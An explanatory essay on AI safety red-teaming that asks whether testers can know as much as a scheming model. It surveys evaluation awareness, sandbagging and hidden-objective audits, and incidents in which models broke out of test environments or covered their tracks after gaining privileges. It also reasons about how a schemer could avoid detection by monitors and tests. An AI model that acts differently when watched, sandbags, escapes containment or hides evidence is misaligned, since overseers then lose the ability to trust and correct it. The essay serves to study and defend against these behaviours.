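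The two results are compatible if the model's behavior depends on what it thinks the testers want. The line that peralice added came close to telling Fable 5.2 what the test measured, while Hsu and Arnesen's models had to work it out and often got it wrong. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI describe the same kind of mistake, in which a model recognizes an alignment test but concludes that it rewards obeying a dangerous instruction. A schemer that wanted to look safe would have to both recognize the test and correctly judge what it rewards. Developers can't count on it to fail, because the models in these studies were not, as far as anyone knows, trying to hide anything.

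A developer also cannot correct its test results by subtracting a standard amount, since the error can go either way. When Anthropic audits its newest models, an AI investigator examines each model's internal activity and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, awareness did so in 43% of audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

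The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, found a much higher rate of suspicion. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This standard is looser than Anthropic's, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it or acting on it.

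A figure like this has to be compared with how often the model suspects a test in real use, because a model that suspects one almost everywhere learns little from its suspicion. Hsu and Arnesen's models sometimes suspected a test in real work, and a cautious schemer that did so would miss real opportunities. The 4% of tests that go unsuspected matter too. If a schemer attacked whenever it didn't suspect a test, and its suspicions in different tests were independent, the chance that it would hold back in all of 100 tests would be 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 2%. A schemer could avoid this by attacking only when it was sure that the situation was real, but recognizing real use is harder than suspecting a test.

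Even direct observation of bad behavior can leave the role of evaluation awareness unclear. In August 2026, UK AISI reported on a test of Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability in which the institute had deliberately left internet access on. The model went beyond the task and affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test. Both explanations predict the same good behavior in the test, so more tests of that kind won't settle the disagreement.

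Counts of evaluation awareness may also be too low, because most of them depend on what a model writes while it reasons. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that a Mythos model has acted as if it knew it was in a test, with no sign of this in its written reasoning. In one test that tempted OpenAI's o3 to falsify records, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at an earlier stage of training to 2.7% in the released model, while misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the graders.

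Anthropic says in a 2026 risk report that its models may understand their situation better than its researchers believe. This is an admission that the company's measurements have limits, and it includes no estimate of how much the models know. It is a good reason for people planning a red-team exercise to assume that the model can recognize real use, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model knows anything that would improve an attack.

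### Learning on the job

A scheming model can learn some of the most useful facts only during deployment. It might find that it has more permissions than its instructions suggest, or that a safeguard is down that day. Red teams can't include such facts in a test unless they already know them.

Developers are sometimes wrong about their own systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports a separate case in which OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into another company's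 database, so they had found a gap that OpenAI had missed.

Neither incident required a scheming model or one that understood its setting well. Claude was falsely told in its instructions that nothing was real. These incidents show that the real setting can contain opportunities that the people responsible for it don't know about, and that a model can come across them during a task.

But knowledge gained in this way rarely stays private. A model learns about its surroundings from the text it reads and the results its tools return, and a developer that keeps full records has the same information. The model's advantage is speed, because it could act on a discovery within minutes, while a developer can take months to find the same information in its records. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 test records, found three of the four incidents. Anthropic found the fourth, which dated from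 January 2026, only after discovering a set of overlooked records in August.

A model also has trouble building up knowledge for an attack over time. It normally starts a new task with no memory of the last one unless the system stores notes for it, and testers can read those notes.

So far there is little sign that models are working out how they are deployed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya manually confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies, based on samples of each. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. This is only mildly reassuring, because it covers only what the models wrote down, and newer models may know more.

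A red team can make up for some of what it can't reproduce by searching the records of past deployments for anything a model could have learned and giving all of it to the attacker at the start. A real model would have to discover these facts one at a time and might miss most of them, so this method would tend to overestimate the risk, which is acceptable in a conservative bound. It fails only for facts that appear in no past record, such as a new tool's faults or a change made the day before.

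### What insiders know and outsiders don't

A developer's own red team starts with most of the facts about the setting. It can look up the model's tools and permissions, read the records of earlier deployments and ask the engineers who built the system. It may not need a copy of the setting at all. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company continuously has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research systems that contain its models. For such a team, few facts about the setting are private to the model, and most of those are facts that nobody at the company knows.

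Outside testers usually lack all of this. Williams and colleagues measured part of the disadvantage by repeating their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent private data. If a misbehavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies and the forecasts are too low, that is roughly the difference between forecasting 4 and forecasting 6.

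Outsiders usually can't see a model's full written reasoning either. When the grading model worked without it, the WildChat error for misaligned behavior rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat still predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The gap is smaller than one might expect, but it probably understates the problem for a red team because it comes from chat conversations, which have little context beyond the text. Permissions and tools matter far more for agents, and no public collection records how a particular company has set them up. Williams and colleagues say that public data would need separate testing before being relied on for agents.

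An outside team can narrow the gap by using its own work as the real deployment. UK AISI took tasks from its staff's actual use of Claude's coding agent, summarized them and ran them through its test setup. If a model still suspected a test, the setup was probably the cause, since the task was genuine. This helps make tests more realistic, but it shows the conditions Claude works under at UK AISI, which differ from those of a model working inside Anthropic.

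The other approach is to give outside evaluators internal access. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned in May that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence from tests in ways that become harder to detect as models improve. In November, OpenAI signed agreements that let Apollo and three other organizations work inside the company. Depending on the assessment, they can see partly trained versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

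Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This limits the public's knowledge more than the testers', and the testers' knowledge matters more for estimating attacks.

None of these studies measured whether knowing facts about a deployment raises an attack's success rate. A developer could test whether this knowledge affects the bound by giving an attacker a full description of the deployment and checking whether the attacker beats the red team's best existing attack.

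Even the developer lacks access to some settings. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with attached files, enterprise customers, and companies that build products on OpenAI's models. A model working inside such a company may read documents and hold permissions that the developer's red team has never seen. To cover that setting, the developer would need the customer to take part in the exercise, or would have to assume that the model knows as much as a well-informed employee there.

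## Obscure knowledge from training data

A model also has knowledge unrelated to the setting in which it is deployed. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and each document slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Nobody chooses a specialty for the model, so the collection includes manuals for abandoned software, conference papers, court records and old forum arguments. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained small research models on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 9,000 years to read that much, and leading models train on far more.

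A red team can recruit experts in cryptography or operating systems, but it can't have a specialist in every subject that a model's training data covers, and its members may not realize which subjects they are missing. A forgotten report that describes a way around some safeguard may be in the training data even if no tester has read it. This is a threat only if the model can recall the report and act on it.

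### How often a fact has to appear

Older models failed to recall most facts that appeared only a few times in their training data. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

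Questions about rare facts might simply be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that many documents had covered. It hardly changed on questions that few had covered, because the model had done badly on those from the start. Extrapolating from BLOOM models of different sizes, the researchers estimated that a model would need thousands or even millions of times as many parameters to do well on rare facts. (The paper gives both a quadrillion and a quintillion as the total.)

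Newer models do much better despite being far smaller than that. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, they gave the model the original article up to the point where the fact appeared and checked whether it could supply the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, and counted the fact as recalled only if the model usually got all four right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but couldn't recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, the share they couldn't recall fell to 11% or 12%.

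The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with its results on facts from the least-viewed fifth.

| | Popular pages | Obscure pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts the model had stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts it could recall directly | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts it could recall after reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

Multiplying the figures for obscure pages shows that the model could produce about 60% of the facts directly and 79% after reasoning. But even an unpopular Wikipedia page is more prominent than a single old forum thread, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other kinds of text.

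If one model remembers an obscure fact, others probably do too. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections and found that they covered the same trivia questions to very similar degrees, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Models from different developers may therefore know many of the same obscure things, and a red team could ask a model it trusts instead of the one it suspects. This would probably work less well for facts from a document that only one developer had collected.

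### Recalling, combining and inventing

The simplest way for a model to know a technique that its testers don't is to remember it from the training data. The developer can search that data if it has some idea what to look for. A model might also combine facts from several documents into a technique that none of them contains, or invent something new. Searching the data won't find these techniques, so testers have to devise the techniques themselves or get a model to produce them.

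In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues showed that models can combine information spread across separate training examples. For example, many documents might each give the distance from the same unnamed city to a known one. No single document identifies the city, but together they imply that it is Paris. The researchers fine-tuned models on five tasks in which the data implied a fact without stating it. The models could state the fact and use it in new tasks without reasoning in writing. Fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting the same examples in the prompt did not. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

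*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this work, finding that models can use facts from earlier training data to draw inferences about examples they see later. Similarly, Betley and colleagues' models could describe habits that no training example had named, which also required inferring a pattern from many examples.

Because the model makes these inferences without writing out its reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning would have nothing to check. But Treutlein and colleagues gathered the clues to each hidden fact into one training set, whereas in ordinary training two halves of a technique might appear in unrelated papers among billions of documents. *Connecting the Dots* calls for more realistic and safety-relevant tests.

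### What the designers of DES knew

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows what can happen when insiders know a technique that outside testers don't. IBM developed the cipher around 1974, after a banking customer asked for a way to encrypt the data that cash machines send. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gave technical advice, and the US made DES a national standard in 1977. The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design.

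Coppersmith, who had been on the IBM team that designed DES, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. This powerful method of attacking ciphers did not appear in the published literature, and the team designed DES to resist it. After talking to the NSA, IBM kept the design criteria secret because they would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers, and the US would have lost an advantage over other countries.

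Outsiders took more than a decade to catch up. Some of the ideas appeared in a 1988 attack on FEAL, a cipher from NTT. In 1989 Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining the method. Sean Murphy published it in 1990, and papers by Shamir and Eli Biham soon followed.

Outsiders could have learned a good deal by testing in the meantime, because the algorithm was published. In 1976 a group that included Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie worked out several of the design rules from the algorithm alone. But they couldn't tell from the rules what the rules were for, and many people suspected that the designers had hidden a weakness in the cipher. In fact, the designers had secretly strengthened it. Once outsiders knew about differential cryptanalysis, they could see that the tables at the center of DES resisted it much better than random tables would have.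 The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* notes that this strongly suggested IBM had known about the method all along.

Suppose an outside team in 1980 had tried to estimate how hard DES was to break. Its best attack might have been to try all 2⁵⁶ keys, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. Biham and Shamir's attack needs only about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages, but the attacker has to choose them all and get a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt them. Coppersmith argues that this is much harder than computing on one's own machine, and that the attack is infeasible in practice. The team's estimate would still have been valid, even though the designers knew an important technique that the team did not.

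The same ignorance could have been disastrous for a cipher not designed to resist the method, because the unknown attack might have been more effective than any published one.

The insiders' knowledge also had gaps. Shortly before Coppersmith wrote, Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, an attack stronger than differential cryptanalysis in some respects. As far as Coppersmith could remember, the team's criteria did not include the rule that would have protected best against it. A weaker rule gave DES some resistance.

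A red team testing a model has one large advantage over cryptographers in the 1970s, who couldn't make IBM's designers work for them. The developer can have its model work on a problem as often as it likes.

### Flaws that experts had missed

Developers have recently found a great deal this way. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious security flaws in open-source software, all of which people had confirmed. Some had gone unnoticed for decades, in projects that automated tools had tested for years. The researchers gave the model standard analysis tools but no special instructions on finding flaws. The following month, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported another 22 flaws, found in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as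 high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025.

The model made these discoveries more by applying general knowledge of how programs fail to publicly available code than by recalling obscure facts. It sometimes also used a project's public history of fixes. The researchers focused on flaws that are fairly easy to confirm, so the total is less informative about flaws that leave a program running normally.

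Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports results that come closer to invention. Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The attack halves the scheme's effective key strength. Earlier research had established what would make such an attack possible, but not whether an attacker could obtain it. The model also found an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher, that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best previous one. Neither result affects systems in use. According to Anthropic, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers a year earlier.

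On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and they are withholding their methods. The weaknesses had always been there, so a safety argument that relied on the affected cryptography would have had a gap that nobody knew about.

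These cases are evidence that models have, or can work out, useful techniques that human experts lack. They also show that testers can obtain such techniques without being experts. The person who worked with the model on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in that kind of cryptography. A red team can use any technique it obtains this way in its own attacks, and the technique is then no longer private to the model.

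But asking once may not be enough. When Anthropic's researcher first set the model to work on AES, it maintained that no improvement was possible. It began to find new ideas only after a message telling it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. It later tried to switch to a different cipher and had to be told to keep going. A red team that stopped at the first answer would have concluded that the model had no new ideas. Nothing indicates that the model was hiding anything, but a scheming model could give the same answer.

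Whether a model finds an attack also depends partly on chance. Two copies of the model looked into the main idea behind the HAWK attack. One dismissed it too early as infeasible, while the other found a way to make it work. A red team that ran only the first copy would have missed the attack.

Testers may also get ideas out of a model faster than they can check them. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, explains that anyone can easily check a complete attack by running the code, but a subtle improvement often needs a human expert, even when there is a formal proof, because someone has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

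The December findings may leave outside red teams in a similar position to cryptographers before 1990. A few people at the two companies and in government know about weaknesses that other testers don't. They have good reasons for keeping these weaknesses secret, but outside teams can't use them in their attacks, and a model might be able to rediscover them.

### From knowing a technique to using it

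A model that has learned a technique may fail to recall it when it needs it. One obstacle is the reversal curse, the trouble models have in recalling a fact in the opposite direction from the one they learned. If a report states that a certain technique defeats a certain safeguard, a model trained on it could answer a question about what the technique does, but a schemer facing the safeguard would have to recall the technique from the safeguard.

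The reversal curse is weaker in current models but still present. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question ran in the same direction as the original text, and 74% when it ran in reverse. Reasoning before answering cut that gap from about nine points to two. When the models only had to pick the answer from a list, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones. A schemer might therefore fail to think of a technique but recognize it in a file it read during a task.

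Training can also reduce the reversal curse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that some training methods help, but only if they make the model practice predicting the item it will later have to recall. Even then, the models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports overcoming the curse by changing only the training data. Because developers are trying to remove this limitation, a red team shouldn't rely on it.

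Defenders may get more lasting help from models' need to reason before they can recall some facts. In Calderon and colleagues' test, leading models could recall between 10% and 20% of the facts only after reasoning. If a scheming model has to write out its reasoning to recall a technique, a monitor that reads this reasoning may see the technique before the model uses it.

A technique that the model has never tried is also hard to carry out. Opus 4.6 hit several dead ends before it found some of the software flaws. Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours for the HAWK attack and about a billion output tokens for the AES attack. Each attack cost roughly $100,000 to develop. In all these cases, the models could run experiments, discard failures and try again without penalty. When Opus 4.6 searched for software flaws, a crash also gave it a clear signal of success.

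A schemer in deployment would rarely get that much practice. A coding agent can run some experiments because running code is part of its job, but hundreds of hours of unexplained work would be conspicuous. The model could still use a technique simple enough to work the first time. But if experts refined a technique before reporting its success rate, the model would probably achieve a lower one.

### Removing documents before training

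A developer can limit the model's knowledge instead of trying to discover all of it. The model then has fewer attacks available, so the red team has fewer to match. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on weapons-related biological knowledge, using publicly available questions as a proxy for more dangerous information.

Their filter first searched every document for terms on a list. The stricter version removed any document with two or more of them, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version, used for part of the data, sent those documents to a small model that judged whether their content was really a concern. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering.

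On the harder of the two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not appear to decline. When the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, the filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

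The main weakness of filtering training data is that the model can still use what it reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well. A schemer normally can't retrain itself, so a filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning matters less here than for a model anyone can download and modify. But a deployed agent may be able to search the web and find the missing document with a single query, though the search would at least appear in the developer's records.

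Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who removed specific abilities from smaller models by training them on filtered data. But when Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) filtered out toxic or harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn a precise fact only from the few documents that contain it, but can pick up a general tendency from almost anywhere. If so, a developer might filter out techniques for evading oversight but couldn't expect to filter out scheming.

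It is unclear how well the method would work for those techniques. Biology has a recognizable vocabulary, and the researchers built their list from more than 24,000 documents on the subject. Ways of defeating oversight could appear in writing on computer security, accounting fraud or stage magic. A broad filter might remove techniques that no tester had heard of, but it would also remove material that teaches a model to write secure code or recognize sabotage. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't measure.

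Filtering training data may work less well on larger models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and small models retain few rare facts, so a few documents that the filter missed would have done little harm. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models store nearly all the facts they were tested on, including those from obscure pages, so such a model might learn a technique from a few missed documents. It might also infer the technique from documents that only hint at it, as the models in *Connecting the Dots* did with simpler facts.

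## Getting the model's knowledge out

A technique stops being private once testers get it out of the model. They can question the model, train it further, read its internal activity, or use AI agents to search for misbehavior. Most of these methods require testers to have some idea of what to look for.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model show it. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French dictionary. The capability is hidden from testers if such a prompt exists and they don't know it. Testers can therefore prove that a model has a capability by finding one prompt that works, but failing to find one doesn't prove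 that the model lacks it.

### Asking

The easiest method is to ask the model, which requires only access to it. This works badly on a model that has learned to deny what it knows. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep a secret when asked about it directly. The first gave hints about a secret word, the second followed an extra instruction that arrived in encoded form, and the third answered every question as if the user were a woman or, in a second version, a man.

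A smaller language model then played the auditor and tried to guess the secret. Two methods helped it most. In one, the tester writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. In the other, the tester has the model write the user's next message, because its secrecy training mainly covered what the assistant says. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender. They mostly failed on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language worked better.

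The auditors had a lot of help, because they knew in advance what kind of secret each model had, and the question about gender had only two possible answers. The experiment shows that testers who know what to ask can often get the answer from a model that withholds it.

Even a model that isn't hiding anything may reveal what it knows only after repeated prompting. An Anthropic researcher found this when Claude insisted that no one could improve on the known attacks on AES.

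### Training on examples

Fine-tuning is more powerful, but testers need examples of the performance they want to see. To measure how many they need, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one otherwise. They therefore knew which abilities were hidden, and could measure how well fine-tuning recovered them without the password.

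For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples from one subject usually unlocked the other locked subjects too, even when each had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many examples were used. This is a serious limitation for a red team if the model's hidden ability exceeds that of anyone who could write an example, because no one can then demonstrate full performance.

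*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which the UK AI Security Institute tried the method under more adversarial conditions. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, or concealed an ability, by underperforming on certain tests unless they received a password. The team trained these two to imitate a real weaker model so that their mistakes looked natural. It also gave two of the three honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to draw suspicion.

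The second team had to find the sandbaggers, and it knew to look for underperformance and which tests might show it. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar fit to deploy, though Cedar sandbagged on almost everything. The second phase added 80 hours and allowed training. The team then identified Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one honest model, but it reversed its one correct answer from the first phase and finished with two out of five.

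Later analysis found that training on one correct answer to a question from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. Detection was still difficult because the same training sometimes improved an honest model, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity matters less for estimating attacks, because a red team needs to know how well the model can perform, not whether it was holding back before.

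However, the example had to come from a task on which the model was underperforming. Training the sandbaggers on tests where they already did their best did not restore their performance on the tests they were sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues also found that examples from outside the locked subjects didn't help much. A model's hidden skill at one kind of attack could therefore stay hidden if the testers had examples only of other kinds.

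### Training with a score

Testers who can recognize a good example but can't write one can use reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues had a locked model write 640 answers, trained it on 64 of the best, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Such methods recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and to explain errors in code. They did worse on math because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

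Training needs an occasional success to build on. If a model produces the useful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a first round of 640 attempts has about a 47% chance of producing it at least once. If the answer comes up only once in a million attempts, all 50 rounds together have about a 3% chance of producing it.

Attacks are easier to score than many other things a model might know. A red team can run a proposed attack in a copy of the deployment and see whether it succeeds. Shen and colleagues scored guesses at a model's backdoor trigger in a similar way. But training in the copy would never reward an attack that depends on a fact about the real system that isn't true of the copy.

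### Answers nobody can check

Testers can't check some of what a model tells them by trying it out, such as whether it has noticed a flaw in their measurements. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center set out the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Latent knowledge is what a model knows but doesn't show in its output.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. The AI predicts the results of each action it could take. One action would let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's prediction includes the theft, but the footage would look normal.

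The developers want to train a reporter, which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it on cases where people know the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would answer those cases correctly. One reports what the AI knows, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

The two reporters give different answers only when people are wrong, and people can't supply the correct answers to train on in those cases, so both reporters get the same score in training. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favor the first kind of reporter and found possible failures in each.

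A red team partly escapes this problem because it can test whether an attack technique works. The problem is more serious for knowledge that can't be tested this way, such as whether the model thinks it is being watched, or whether it knows that an action testers have labeled harmless is in fact harmful.

### Testing a suspicion

A different difficulty arises when testers don't think to ask about something at all. Fine-tuning can reduce it a little. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, found a way to test for a suspected behavior without knowing what sets it off. They train the model on blatant examples of the behavior but update only a random share of the trainable weights, usually 3% to 25%. A model that already has the behavior in some situations tends to learn to show it everywhere. A model that doesn't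 have it struggles to learn it with so few weights. They measure the difference with a ratio:

R = score after training some of the weights / score after training all of them

The score is how strongly the model shows the behavior after training.

In the first experiment, Kane and colleagues planted a different bad behavior in each of five copies of a small model. The behaviors appeared only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review the reply. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from clean ones, but limited training distinguished all five. Training on examples of a related behavior, rather than the hidden behavior itself, was enough for seven models that other researchers had built to test audits.

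The method also worked on behavior that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviors.

This is one of the few positive results for a hidden behavior that arose naturally. But the researchers already knew which behavior the model had, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A red team could use the method to check a long list of suspected behaviors, but it wouldn't alert them to a behavior missing from the list.

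### Reading internal activity

Testers can also look for knowledge in a model's internal activity, without relying on its answers. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the activity into a weighted mix of patterns from a learned dictionary. A person or another model then labels each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it most. Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with ordinary English, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains.

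1. One model, the verbalizer, receives the internal activity at some point in a text and writes a description of it.
2. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the activity.
3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared difference between the original activity, h, and the reconstruction, ĥ:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Nobody has to supply examples of the knowledge or know what it is, so the descriptions could in principle mention something no tester suspected.

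Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions contain knowledge that a model can't report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays by foreign students, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the student's native language. They asked in 32 ways, giving the model either the text or descriptions of its activity while reading the text. With almost every phrasing, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the tool would have less to uncover in a stronger model on this test.

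The descriptions can also be wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that training penalizes leaving out something important, because the reconstruction gets worse, but doesn't penalize a false detail that leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee more useful descriptions. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on every test rose during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a math answer then fell, while reconstruction kept improving.

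Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final training phase in which a judge rewarded true statements and penalized false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. Running the tool on every word of a long transcript takes too much compute, so testers have to choose where to look or average the activity over longer passages.

Anthropic has nevertheless used these tools to audit real models. During the training of Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned. In a separate case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised a way to gain extra privileges on a system and then removed the evidence. The tools described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. These cases are valuable because nobody planted the behavior, but that also means there is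 no known answer to check the descriptions against.

Karvonen and colleagues tested such tools on natural behavior for which they did have an answer key. Opus 4.8 was no better at predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behavior when it had either kind of autoencoder, or a third tool that answers questions about internal activity. The natural language descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior. But for edits that did change the behavior, they identified that part of the prompt as the cause only 0.6% of the time.

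Similar tools had helped in earlier studies of planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted secret looks out of place, as when a hidden word is active in a conversation where nobody has mentioned it. The cause of a natural behavior is usually something already in the conversation, so it doesn't stand out. An obscure attack technique might stand out if it became active in a model during unrelated work. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against using these tools to explain behavior than against using them to find private knowledge.

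Such tools can find knowledge only while the model is using it. In Cywiński and colleagues' experiments, reading internal activity generally helped the auditor, but less than the best prompting methods did, partly because a model could refuse a direct question without calling up the secret internally, which left nothing to detect. A red team looking for an attack technique would have to put the model in a situation where the technique is relevant, and the team may not know what that situation is.

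Karvonen and colleagues point out that in its published reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic mostly hedges about how far to trust what such tools find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the wider field, finds it unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the critical failures that behavioral tests handle badly.

### Searching without a target

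In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed the systems that score AI answers would rate highly, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

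Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a test for AI auditors. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained every version not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 knew that each model had a planted behavior but not which one. It questioned the model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

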